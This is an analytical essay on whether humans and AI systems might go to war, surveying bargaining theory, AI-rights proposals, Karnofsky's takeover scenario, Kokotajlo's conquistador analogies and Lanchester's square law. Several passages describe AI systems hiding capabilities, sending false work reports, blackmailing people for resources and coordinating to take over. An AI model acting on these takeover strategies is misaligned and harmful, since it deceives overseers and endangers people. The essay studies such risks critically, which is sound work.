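Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI systems to gain strength. AI models become more accurate by predictable amounts as developers use more data and computing power, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. AI systems increasingly help improve AI, so each advance could speed up the next.

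Sudden gains are the most dangerous, because gradual ones leave time for both sides to keep adjusting the terms. One of Goldstein's examples of a sudden shift is Iraq's nuclear programme, which Israel tried to stop by attacking a reactor in 1981. A fast shift also leaves the declining side less time to find allies or build up its strength.

In this part of Goldstein's argument, it is mainly humans who have a reason to attack. A rising power usually gains by waiting, though an AI side that expected a preventive attack might hide its abilities or strike first. People can switch off a weak system with almost no loss, and few would call that a war, but the longer they wait, the more damage a fight would do to both sides.

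A reader of Goldstein's summary on LessWrong objected that the world would not contain one united human party and one united AI party. Rival governments and companies each benefit from more capable AI, so the humans who stood to lose power as a group might never act together. This disunity makes a preventive attack by humans less likely, but it also makes it harder for them to agree on a cap on AI capabilities, the remedy Goldstein proposes.

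### Deals that change the balance of power

Some concessions strengthen the side that receives them. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a few small islands from Finland to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more, which led to a war both sides would have preferred to avoid. Baliga and Sjöström call the general problem "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave, but they came back for more.

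Goldstein expects the central disputes between humans and AI systems to be over things that would themselves shift power. Being allowed to improve itself would help an AI system pursue almost any goal, but it would also make the AI side stronger. Letting people turn the system off would hinder those goals and make the AI side weaker. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift some power.

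People and AI systems might be able to avoid war over computing power by making a series of small deals. Baliga and Sjöström report that such deals may prevent war if power grows smoothly with wealth and the sides can keep short-term promises. Fearon likewise finds that war over a source of power occurs only if even the smallest possible concession would cause a jump in the odds of winning. Computing power comes in small units, so people could allow AI systems a little more, see what happened, and then negotiate again. This would fail if a small increase in computing power sometimes produced a large jump in ability.

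An off-switch is hard to divide. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things the parties can't divide are really commitment problems. Humans and an AI could toss a coin for the switch or give it to a neutral party, but the loser might not respect the result, and the neutral party might not stay neutral.

The rising side can also reassure its rival by giving up some of its new strength. European states that gained territory in the age of balance-of-power politics sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which reduced the incentive for a preventive war. An AI side could do something similar by accepting a limit on its hardware, provided people could check that it complied.

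### Limits that both sides can recognise

Once a war has started, both sides may still want to keep it limited. Goldstein represents this choice with a game that economists call a stag hunt. Each side faces the following payoffs.

| | The other side holds back | The other side wages total war |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.4 | 0 |
| Wage total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Each side does best if both hold back, which is worth 0.4 to it, and worst if it holds back alone, which is worth 0. If the other side holds back with probability *q*, restraint is worth 0.4*q* on average, and total war is worth 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), or 0.1 + 0.2*q*. Restraint is better only if *q* is greater than one half. Two sides that both want a limited war will therefore fight a total one if each thinks the other is more likely than not to wage total war.

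Fearon thinks that two states could easily solve a problem like this by talking, if coordination were the only difficulty. In a similar game described by Baliga and Sjöström, each side also suspects that the other might prefer to attack whatever happens. Players who are only slightly reluctant to fight will attack out of fear of such an opponent. This gives more reluctant players a reason to attack too, and under some conditions everyone attacks. Talking can help but does not always solve the problem, since an aggressive side would also claim to be peaceful. Humans would know much less about an AI side's preferences than about another government's, so this suspicion could be much stronger than it is between states.

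Enemies that can't trust each other's words often rely on focal points. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people can coordinate without speaking if one option stands out. If several players must all pick the same positive number to win a prize, they tend to pick 1. Schelling thought that limited war depends on similarly conspicuous lines. A coastline works well because crossing water is unmistakable, while an advance of a few miles on land is a matter of degree. China and the United States confined their fighting in the 1950s to Korea, and the lines between conventional weapons and gas or nuclear weapons have also served as limits.

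A limit on fighting is more stable if it protects both sides. In 1962 the American defence secretary Robert McNamara proposed that the United States aim at an enemy's forces and spare its cities, to give the enemy the strongest possible reason to spare American cities. Goldstein doubts that humans could offer an AI side a similar exchange. Any general-purpose AI system might be able to join the fighting, which would leave no AI civilians to spare. The AI side might also have no cities or farmland. Tit for tat, in which each side copies the other's last move, requires an equivalent act to return.

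Geography would also make peace harder to keep. The data centres that AI systems run on may be inside human cities, so people might be unable to attack them without killing many civilians. Human armies become weaker as they move further from home, which helps to keep peace between distant countries, but distance may weaken attacks through computer networks much less.

Goldstein is right that many familiar limits would be missing, but the AI side would still have something to lose, since it would need computers, electricity and factories to make replacement chips. A data centre inside a city might protect the people around it, because an AI side that destroyed the city would lose the data centre too. This protection would be weak if the AI side could easily copy itself elsewhere.

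Goldstein suggests that people could deliberately create some of the missing limits on war. Developers could keep civilian and military AI systems separate. Humans could announce in advance which computer cluster they would destroy in retaliation for each city destroyed, a "price list" of the kind the physicist Leo Szilard proposed during the Cold War. They could also give AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that any fighting would centre on its borders.

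The price list would probably be the easiest of these to set up, since it doesn't require changing the nature of AI. It would deter an AI side only if humans could find and destroy the computers on the list. The territory would also have to contain things the AI side needed, or the AI side could lose it and fight on.

Goldstein briefly mentions other causes that the bargaining model leaves out. AI systems might force people to decide so quickly that they make more mistakes. Leaders might blame AI for unemployment and start a conflict as a distraction, which is why some historians think Argentina's rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. People might also come to fear AI systems, as ethnic groups sometimes fear their neighbours when their own status is falling.

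### The case for expecting a settlement

Goldstein shows that the usual causes of war could be present between humans and AI systems, and perhaps unusually strong. But those causes are also present between many states that never fight. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a particular war began to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. So Goldstein's argument is a reason to raise our estimate of the chance of war, but it doesn't establish how high that estimate should be.

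Matthew Barnett, however, is sympathetic to the idea that law and trade could keep the peace. In a 2024 forum post, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, he shared a proposal of the same name to give AI systems some legal rights, and wrote that it matched many of his views. Goldstein writes that a LessWrong discussion between Barnett and Wei Dai partly inspired his paper.

People who expect a compromise argue that capable AI systems could become rich lawfully. If they work better and faster than humans, they can sell their labour and soon own most of the economy. Trying to seize the rest by force would be risky and might gain them little. As humans become weaker, they become easier to defeat but also less of a threat.

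AI systems might also want property to be secure for their own protection, since each would live among other AI systems, some of them stronger. A system that helped rob humans would weaken the rules that protected its own wealth, and newer models would soon make it obsolete too. Societies don't usually confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, even though the old could hardly resist, partly because younger people expect to grow old.

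Critics reply that AI systems could keep the peace among themselves and still exclude humans from it. Once machines did all the work, the land and materials under human cities might be worth more than anything people produced. Supporters answer that humans could live on income from shares and other property, as pensioners do. That income would last only as long as the AI systems dominating the economy kept treating human property as covered by the same rules as their own.

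The argument from lawful wealth is most convincing when many AI systems compete and none can be sure of winning a fight. It does not rule out AI systems taking over without violence by buying almost everything.

### Property and contract rights for AI

The proposal that Barnett shared, Salib and Goldstein's law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), starts from a bleaker model than the stag hunt. In their view, humans and misaligned AI systems, meaning systems with goals that people don't want, would by default face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do better by destroying or permanently disempowering the other, whatever the other did, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

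Fearon's example of two gunslingers shows how the advantage of striking first can lead to war. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight face to face. Suppose that whoever attacks first has a 70 per cent chance of victory and that each side loses the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. Each then needs more than 60 per cent of the prize to prefer peace, and they can't both have that much. The prospect of future dealings doesn't help, because there are none once one gunslinger has killed the other.

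Salib and Goldstein think a right for AIs not to be needlessly harmed, like the one some animals have, would have little effect. According to *Beyond Control*, a summary of their argument on LessWrong, a peace based on such a promise could collapse with the slightest change in the balance of power.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they point out that corporations and nation-states already have such rights. Humans and AI systems could then carry out many small transactions over a long period. Neither side would risk much on any one transaction, and a side that attacked would lose all the later ones. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from this trade to far exceed the gains from war, and they compare its effect to the way trade between countries tends to keep the peace.

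In the two-round example, waiting left humans 0.36 worse off than fighting. Trade would make up the difference if war would end all of it and humans gained 0.18 from it in each round. But the AI side sets the terms in the second round, so it could claim that round's gains from trade as well. Humans would then need to gain the full 0.36 in the first round, which is more than a third of the prize.

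Giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts would not stop power from shifting toward them. Trade gives both sides more to lose from war, but the AI side keeps growing stronger, and owning property may speed this up by giving it money to buy more computing power. Contracts also depend on courts that can enforce them. Human courts can hold a company to its promises because the state is stronger than the company, but an AI side that became stronger than the state could ignore their rulings.

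*Against Coercion* (2026) makes a similar proposal, under which AI systems would own their computing resources and their weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. It argues that a much stronger AI would remain loyal to this arrangement because AI systems would need it for protection against each other as well as against humans. This is more promising than relying on human courts, because other AI systems could enforce the arrangement. However, it works only while power is spread among many AI systems, and only if they see an attack on humans as a threat to themselves.

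AI systems might also be able to bind themselves in ways that human governments can't. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) examines commitments for AI agents that come with formal guarantees, but the guarantees depend on assumptions that someone still has to check. In one example, a payment ledger is reliable only if the payment service enforces its spending limits. A promise not to exploit a military advantage would be much harder to write in this form, and the AI side might later control the machines meant to enforce it.

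The ability to make unbreakable commitments could even make war more likely. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI agents could use such commitments to threaten and extort others, and that rivals might race to commit first. Schelling illustrated the danger with two people bargaining by post. If each signs a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, and the offers are incompatible, neither can accept a deal that both would have preferred.

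## The view that it would be a one-sided conquest

Some writers expect AI systems to become so strong that they would lose too little in a war with humans to make a bargain worthwhile. These writers think such a war would resemble the conquest of one people by a far more capable one, which can be almost over before the defenders understand what they are facing.

### Winning by weight of numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems could defeat humanity even if they were no smarter than people. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he considers what would happen if AI systems tried to do this, leaving aside why they would want to.

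His argument depends on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. He imagines that around 2036 someone builds a system that can do anything a person working remotely on a computer can do. Adapting figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running each copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

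The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power each one needs. Cotra's central estimate of this is ten times higher than Karnofsky's, which by itself would reduce the number to about 30 million. However, Karnofsky notes that her central estimates together would give more copies than his figures do, because they also assume that training takes much more computing power.

The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the computers they already use. Karnofsky thinks there could soon be billions of copies. He compares them to a planet of highly skilled people trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

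AI systems might also be fast. Raising a human adult takes about 20 years, whereas an AI system can copy itself almost at once and work without breaks, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). That book is by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the same book, explains that computer chips switch so much faster than neurons that machines could in principle think thousands of times faster than people. At a thousand times human speed, an AI system would do nearly three years of human thinking in a day.

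Karnofsky argues that switching the computers off might not work as a defence, because AI systems would behave well until they had a "headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and factories. They might trick or blackmail people into renting it for them, or promise them good treatment later. They might also take over a company's own servers while sending its managers false reports of useful work. If the headquarters had enough weapons, governments could be as reluctant to attack it as they are to attack many small countries. AI systems elsewhere would join in when they had a good chance of winning, much as people under a hated government avoid hopeless revolts and then rise together.

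*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that research produces economic value only when someone turns it into products. Three hundred million extra engineers could design weapons very quickly, but mines, factories and power stations would limit how fast anyone could build them. Karnofsky's headquarters would face the same limit, so the number of AI copies is a poor measure of military strength.

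Karnofsky also assumes that the AI systems are all on the same side. His scenario explicitly starts from the premise that people, "for some weird reason", keep building systems that coordinate to overthrow them. Without that premise, the 300 million copies are a workforce, and many of them might help humans.

### Losing to something nobody foresaw

Yudkowsky and Soares think the result of a war with superintelligence is an "easy call" to predict, but the method is a "hard call". AI Frontiers illustrates this with their example of Stockfish, a chess program that will beat any human. Nobody can predict which moves it will play, because anyone who could would be as good at chess as the program.

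Their best guess is that AI would use technology people did not think was possible, which they compare to "the Aztecs facing down guns". Another of their examples, which Quirk mentions in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, is an ancient blacksmith learning to build a refrigerator. A smith who knew nothing about how gases behave under pressure could follow the instructions perfectly and still be surprised when the box got cold. If the examples are sound, people's failure to think of a convincing way for AI to defeat them is very weak evidence that it couldn't.

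Chess is a favourable example for this view, however, because both players start with equal forces and know the rules, and Stockfish has a long record of wins. Stockfish would still lose to a competent amateur if it started with a king and two pawns against a full set of pieces. A new AI system in a laboratory might begin a war at a similar disadvantage, so its chances would depend on its resources as well as its skill.

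Kraus makes a related objection, that intelligence is not the same as power. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually builds microscopic factories that copy themselves. Kraus points out that people could make most of these steps harder, for example by guarding AI models and laboratories better. He also doubts that an AI only somewhat cleverer than people could invent such factories quickly, because experiments take time. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI would learn far more than people do from existing data and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could greatly speed up research.

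MIRI says its research leadership would put the chance of human extinction at more than 90 per cent unless governments act soon and aggressively. The argument from unforeseeable methods can't justify an estimate that high by itself. It explains why a list of known threats would be incomplete, but it doesn't show that an unknown method exists, or that an AI could find and use it before people noticed. The comparison with the Aztecs is more useful because historians know a good deal about how they lost, and guns played a small part in their defeat.

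### Three conquests

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for forecasting AI, argues that an AI starting in a laboratory with almost no resources may not need to become stronger than the rest of the world combined before it can take over by force. He cites the Spanish and Portuguese conquests, in which three small forces won without that much strength, though he warns that he is not a historian.

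Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 and marched inland, fighting some local peoples and allying with others. The Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, let him into the capital, Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000 people. Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him. The expedition was illegal, so the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice its size to arrest Cortés. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. In 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan rose against the Spanish, who fought their way out with heavy losses. They took refuge in Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs, and returned the next year with a huge army of native allies.

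Francisco Pizarro also took an emperor hostage after promising to come in peace. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just won a civil war against his brother. Pizarro gave orders to the Incas through him, then killed him and continued to rule through puppet emperors. One of these, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital, Cuzco. The Spanish needed about 40 years to gain full control.

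The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque set out to control trade in the Indian Ocean by seizing its most important ports. His enemies were technologically advanced, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did.

| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Afonso in the Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1519–21 | 1532–72 | 1506–13 |
| European soldiers | About 500 at first, about 1,000 at the final siege | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
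| Enemy | An empire of several million people | An empire larger than the Aztec one | Several much richer states |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 at the final siege | Some of the Inca generals and their troops | Rivals of the local rulers |
| Part played by epidemics | Smallpox struck both sides from 1520 | An epidemic struck before the Spanish invaded | None |

### Weapons and disease

Spanish guns took about two minutes to reload, and the soldiers mostly fought with swords. According to Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, given after he read histories of the conquests, many soldiers also swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He accepts that armour mattered but points out that the Spanish were nearly destroyed several times. Horses may have mattered more than guns, because infantry who had never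 faced a cavalry charge had no practised way to stop one.

Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He therefore credits the Spanish with better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests. Pizarro's plan closely resembled what Cortés had done, whereas Atahualpa had never dealt with such an enemy. Kokotajlo calls this explanation a guess, and it is hard to test because the Spanish victory is the main evidence that they were better diplomats.

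Much of the written evidence also comes from the winners. *The Aztec Empire*, an article by Gardiner in a student history journal, says that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and the native people as childlike. In a popular story, the Aztecs welcomed Cortés as a god, but the historian Camilla Townsend points out that he never mentioned this in his letters at the time. According to The Guardian's review of her book *Fifth Sun*, the story began to circulate only decades later. Writers who use the Aztecs to show how a superior mind would bewilder people should be careful not to rely on it.

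Disease is the most serious challenge to Kokotajlo's explanation. People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox and several other diseases that the Europeans brought. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that these diseases gave the invaders their advantage. If so, the conquests are much weaker evidence of what a small, clever force can achieve.

Kokotajlo replied that smallpox arrived with the soldiers sent to arrest Cortés, after he had already taken Moctezuma hostage. It also killed Cortés's native allies, and Tenochtitlan still had enough defenders to fight a long and bitter siege. He concluded that disease contributed fairly little to the victory, which seems too strong. The epidemic killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, within months of his taking power, and losing leaders can weaken an army that still has plenty of soldiers. In Peru, an epidemic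 probably killed the emperor whose sons then fought the civil war.

Of the three campaigns, only Afonso's succeeded without help from an epidemic, which is why Kokotajlo relies on it. But it also had the most modest aim. Afonso took ports, where Portuguese ships and cannon were most useful, and did not try to conquer the empires behind them. At one point Kokotajlo allowed for a weaker conclusion, that a small force with a moderate advantage can take over a large region that is already in chaos.

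Nobody planned the epidemics that helped the Spanish conquer the Americas. The Spanish benefited because many of them were immune, having survived the same diseases as children. An AI side would not even need immunity, because it could not catch human diseases.

### The armies that fought beside the Spanish

By Kokotajlo's figures, about 99 per cent of the army attacking Tenochtitlan in the final siege was native. The attackers may have been as numerous as the defenders, whom he puts at 80,000 to 300,000 warriors. So the Spanish joined one side of a war between native peoples and helped it win, rather than defeating an enemy hundreds of times larger by themselves.

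The peoples of Mexico did not see themselves as a single side. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk cited the historian Matthew Restall, whose *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* describes mutually hostile groups that sought allies against the strongest local power. The Tlaxcalans reasonably allied with a few hundred well-armed foreigners against an old enemy, and had little reason to think the foreigners would end up ruling everyone. The Spanish later broke treaties with their native allies, although the Tlaxcalans kept a favoured status. For years, the new rulers relied on local nobles and the Aztec tribute system.

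Kokotajlo describes a military takeover as a diplomatic process, in which a claimant to power persuades people to obey by becoming a better focal point than its rivals. Each victory attracts allies who help win the next one. In the discussion after his talk, he said that, based on equipment alone, he would have expected the Spanish to beat a force about ten times their size, but they defeated empires thousands of times larger. Another participant suggested that conquest works somewhat like an epidemic, and Kokotajlo agreed. On this view, once an invader gains more from each victory than it loses, its final gains depend mainly on how much there is to conquer, and only a little on the size of its first advantage.

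This model makes conquest by AI harder to predict. At the start, an outside observer could see almost no difference between an AI side just below the threshold, which would soon fail, and one just above it, which might keep growing. Growth also has limits. One participant estimated that premodern empires rarely held more than about 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which reached about 110 million, broke up within a generation. Long distances and language barriers helped to limit these empires, but would hinder software much less.

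### Whether humans would help an AI side

Kokotajlo suggests picturing a war in which humans with AI advisers defeat other humans, and the advisers end up in charge. The humans they had advised would then put down rebellions for them. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* likewise argues that a superintelligence could begin with few resources of its own, as Cortés did, and exploit existing discontent.

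An AI side might find allies more easily than Cortés did, because its allies wouldn't have to know they were on its side. A government that was losing a war could hand over more and more decisions to an AI system without feeling that it had changed sides. Individuals could work for money. AI Frontiers gives the example of Truth Terminal, an AI account on the social network X, which asked for money to rent a server and received cryptocurrency donations now worth more than $50 million. Sending money to an odd online character is very different from helping it fight a war, but an AI side's headquarters would need money and property long before it needed soldiers.

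The AI side would depend most on human help at the start, when people could still refuse to give it. But each government or company might accept a useful offer from the AI for fear that a rival would accept first. The native peoples of Mexico faced a similar problem, but they could not have read about an earlier case, as people today can.

### Whether humans would have AI allies

Humans might also have AI systems on their side. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* discusses proposals that the programmer Vitalik Buterin made in reply to a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI takes over. One is that people should have AI systems that are explicitly loyal to them and run on their own computers. Kokotajlo answered that in the version of the scenario that ends in takeover, nobody ever learns how to make AI systems loyal to anyone, and by the time someone might, the leading systems are too powerful.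 Another participant thought it mattered more whether people could tell which systems were loyal.

*The Polarity Problem* considers a world in which each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humans have a 10 per cent chance of a friendly winner. If ten systems survive and their values are independent, the chance that at least one is friendly is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. With 22 systems, it passes 90 per cent. But on average there would be nine unfriendly systems for every friendly one, so humans and their friendly allies might still lose. The systems' values would also probably not be independent. Systems trained in the same way could all have the same fault, and a million copies of one model would count as only one system in this calculation.

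Allies can be useful without being powerful. Kraus suggests that cheap, fast language models could watch more capable ones for signs of hostile plans by reading their messages and memories. This would be most useful before a war, while the hostile systems still had to hide their plans.

### Whether many AI systems would act as one

Karnofsky replies to people who trust in a balance of power that it won't help if AI systems as a group have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate against them. In that case, all that matters is the total strength of the AI systems compared with that of humans.

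Yudkowsky expects such cooperation. In the ideal version, AI systems would read each other's code, bargain over the future and adopt a single set of goals that gave each at least as much as it could win by fighting. In *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), Bayesian Investor doubts that the process would go so smoothly, because an AI's values may not exist in a form that others can read, and a system could lie about which code it is running. The same problems of trust make peace between states difficult, though copies of one model would have fewer of them.

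Kokotajlo thinks the AI side might win without much unity, as the European conquerors did. Cortés fought the governor's troops in the middle of his campaign, Pizarro's men fought a civil war over Peru, and Afonso took the port of Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival. Kokotajlo says he can't fully explain why the Europeans could exploit divisions among local people, while local people didn't do the same to them. He supposes that the conquerors were united in the ways that mattered.

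Rivalry between the victors saved Paraguay, but the Spanish factions in Peru were fighting over how to divide what they had already taken. Rivalry between AI systems would protect people only if some of those systems stood to lose from others taking control of humanity.

Competition between AI systems could also make an attack come sooner. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* considers AI systems that expect to become weaker compared with newer ones. Such a system would have a motive for preventive war, even at poor odds. Cortés had a similar reason to gamble, because he faced arrest if he went home with nothing. A hasty attack would be more likely to fail and might give people the warning they needed.

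### Where the invaders came from

The Aztecs could not attack Spain. If they had killed Cortés and all his men, another expedition could have sailed from Cuba, and the Aztecs would have had to win again. A new AI system has no comparable base beyond the reach of its human opponents.

Kokotajlo says the conquests were more or less complete before much help came from home. That is true of large armies, but small reinforcements mattered. Despite heavy losses, Cortés had about twice as many Spaniards at the final siege as when he landed, and many of the newcomers had come to arrest him. The headquarters Karnofsky describes is meant to give the AI side the home base it lacks. It would have to grow inside territory that humans controlled, so people might find it while it was still small. An AI side could keep copies in many places and survive losing most of them, but each discovery would warn its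 enemies.

AI systems would also start out on computers that people own and can inspect, and they would rely on people for electricity and new chips. The Aztecs had no comparable way to examine what the conquistadors were thinking. On the other hand, human conquerors have to get inside a city before they can control it, while companies and governments install AI systems in their most important operations themselves.

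An AI side inside human infrastructure would be in a position similar to that of Cortés when he lived as a guest in Moctezuma's palace. Living there let Cortés take Moctezuma hostage and govern through him, but it also let the people of the city surround his whole force, and he lost a large part of it when they did. The AI side could do enormous damage, but its enemies could reach it until it had somewhere else to go.

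### Conquests that failed

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had picked his cases to suit his argument, since conquests become famous by succeeding. He replied that three such conquests by people from one small region within a few years could hardly be a coincidence, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. He had not heard of Afonso when he started writing, but he predicted from the first two conquests that there would be a third, and then found Afonso's.

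When someone at his talk asked about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had failed to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Hernando de Soto landed there in 1539 with more than 600 soldiers and many horses. He found no empire to capture, conquered nothing, and lost about half his men. Afonso also failed to take Aden in 1513.

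These failures are consistent with Kokotajlo's main claim that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region, since one success is enough to prove it. But the failures make the conquests a poor guide to how often a small AI side would succeed. They also suggest that a centralised empire can be easier to conquer than scattered peoples, because an invader who captures the ruler can use the existing government. A world that ran on a few large computer systems might be vulnerable in the same way.

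Peoples who survived the first attack often learned quickly. The Mapuche of southern Chile killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, in 1553. Their leader, Lautaro, had learned about horses as Valdivia's servant. The Mapuche soon had their own cavalry, and they stayed independent for another three centuries. But they had years to adapt between campaigns, and an enemy that thought a thousand times faster would have given them much less time.

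## How much more effective weapons would matter

European armies, like the Mapuche, adapted to their enemies' weapons. As weapons improved between the seventeenth century and the twentieth, the share of an army killed or wounded on an average day of battle fell. This is evidence against expecting a war with AI to be the deadliest ever simply because one side would have better weapons.

### Why deadlier weapons did not make battles deadlier

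The best-known figures come from Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel. In 1964 the US Army, which was studying tactical nuclear weapons, hired his research group to trace how new weapons had changed war since antiquity. The group drew on 58 case studies by 21 authors, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (2017).

The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's final report, *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), includes a lethality index for comparing any two weapons in history. To calculate it, Dupuy's team multiplied the number of strikes a weapon could make in an hour by the number of people each strike could hit and the chance that a hit would put someone out of action. They then multiplied by factors for range, accuracy and reliability. For the American army's 1903 rifle, this gave 600 × 1 × 0.8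 × 1.894 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 778. A sword scored 20, because the team assumed 100 blows an hour and thought one in five would disable an enemy.

| Weapon | Lethality index |
|---|---|
| Sword or pike | 20 |
| Longbow | 34 |
| Eighteenth-century flintlock musket | 47 |
| American rifle of 1903 | 778 |
| First World War machine gun | 12,730 |
| French 75 mm field gun | 340,000 |
| Second World War medium tank | 2.2 million |
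| 20-kiloton nuclear bomb | 48.6 million |

Several of these inputs are guesses, and the team admitted choosing the range factor partly by intuition. They also assumed that the enemy stood in a solid block, with four square feet per person. The nuclear bomb scores 48.6 million because that many people, packed this tightly, would fit into the roughly seven square miles its blast would devastate. The Hiroshima bomb was a little smaller, and it killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of 1945.

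Armies stopped standing in solid blocks. Dupuy's team estimated how much ground 100,000 soldiers occupied in each of four wars, and the total lethality of their weapons.

| War | Area held by 100,000 soldiers (square miles) | Combined lethality index (millions) | Index per square mile (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 8 | 5.5 | 0.7 |
| American Civil War | 10 | 14.3 | 1.4 |
| First World War | 140 | 232.8 | 1.7 |
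| Second World War | 1,727 | 1,280.5 | 0.7 |

From Napoleon to the Second World War, the combined index rose about 233-fold and the area about 215-fold, so firepower per square mile hardly changed. It was about twice as high in the two wars in between, when armies had new weapons but had not yet worked out how to fight with them.

How soldiers used their weapons could matter more than the weapons themselves. At Austerlitz in 1805, Napoleon's army and its Austrian and Russian enemies had similar muskets. By the team's estimate, the French caused one casualty for every 4 or 5 muskets they had, while their enemies caused one for every 25. The true gap was smaller, because the team counted prisoners as casualties and the French took many.

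Later work supports the decline in daily losses but raises doubts about its cause. Christopher Lawrence, who runs The Dupuy Institute, examined 605 engagements from 1600 onwards. Dupuy had dated the decline from 1600, but Lawrence found that daily losses stayed roughly level until the Napoleonic Wars and then began to fall. He also tried to find a formula linking losses to how far armies spread out, but none fitted. He suspects that longer firing ranges and better use of cover also played a part.

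Armies came to lose a smaller share of their soldiers per day of battle, but this did not necessarily make wars less deadly, because battles that used to last a day came to last for weeks or months. An army that loses 1 per cent of its soldiers a day for a month loses more than one that loses 15 per cent in one day. Dupuy's figures also leave out civilians, who made up most of the dead in the Second World War. People in a city are less able than soldiers to protect themselves by spreading out and digging trenches, because most of them have to stay near their homes and food.

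### How far quality can make up for numbers

An AI side might start with far fewer fighting machines than humans have soldiers. In 1914, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much better a force's weapons must be to make up for its smaller numbers.

Suppose force *A* has *A* members, each of whom disables α enemies an hour, and force *B* has *B* members, each of whom disables β. Each side loses members at a rate that depends on the size and skill of the other:

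d*A*/d*t* = −β*B* and d*B*/d*t* = −α*A*

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives α*A* d*A* = β*B* d*B*. Integrating both sides shows that α*A*² − β*B*² stays the same throughout the battle. If this difference is positive, *A* still has members left when *B* has none. A force's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is why this is called the square law.

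If 1,000 machines fought 10,000 soldiers, the soldiers would outnumber them 10 to 1. The effect of numbers is squared, so each machine would have to be 100 times as effective as a soldier for the two sides to be equal. If each soldier disables a machine every thousand hours, together they disable 10 an hour, or 1 per cent of the machines. To match that rate, the machines have to disable 1 per cent of the soldiers an hour, which is 100 soldiers, so each machine must disable one soldier every ten hours. If the machines were only 50 times as effective, they would all be destroyed and about 7,100 soldiers would be left.

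The machines would have a much easier task if the soldiers arrived in ten separate groups of 1,000. Each group would have a hundredth of the strength of the whole army, so the strengths of the ten groups would add up to a tenth. Machines 10 times as effective as soldiers could then match them. Disunity among humans could therefore help an AI side as much as a tenfold improvement in its weapons, which fits how the Spanish won in Mexico.

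Lanchester assumed that everyone on each side could see and shoot at the enemy, that they switched to a new target as soon as they hit one, and that nobody ran away. Real armies usually give up long before they are destroyed. Dupuy's team put a defeated army's typical losses at 40 per cent in the sixteenth century and 30 per cent in the Thirty Years' War.

The law doesn't apply to civilians who have scattered and are hiding. The attackers have to find them first, which gets harder as fewer are left. If an AI side could find and kill half of the remaining population every month, it would take 13 months to reduce 8 billion people to just under a million, and 21 months to reduce them to about 4,000. Killing those last 4,000 would take another year, almost as long as killing the first 99.99 per cent. In practice it would probably take longer, since the survivors would be the people who were best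 at hiding or lived in the most remote places.

Better sensors and more searchers would help a great deal with this search, but better weapons would help little because a rifle is enough to kill someone who has been found.

### Fear, fatigue and refusal to kill

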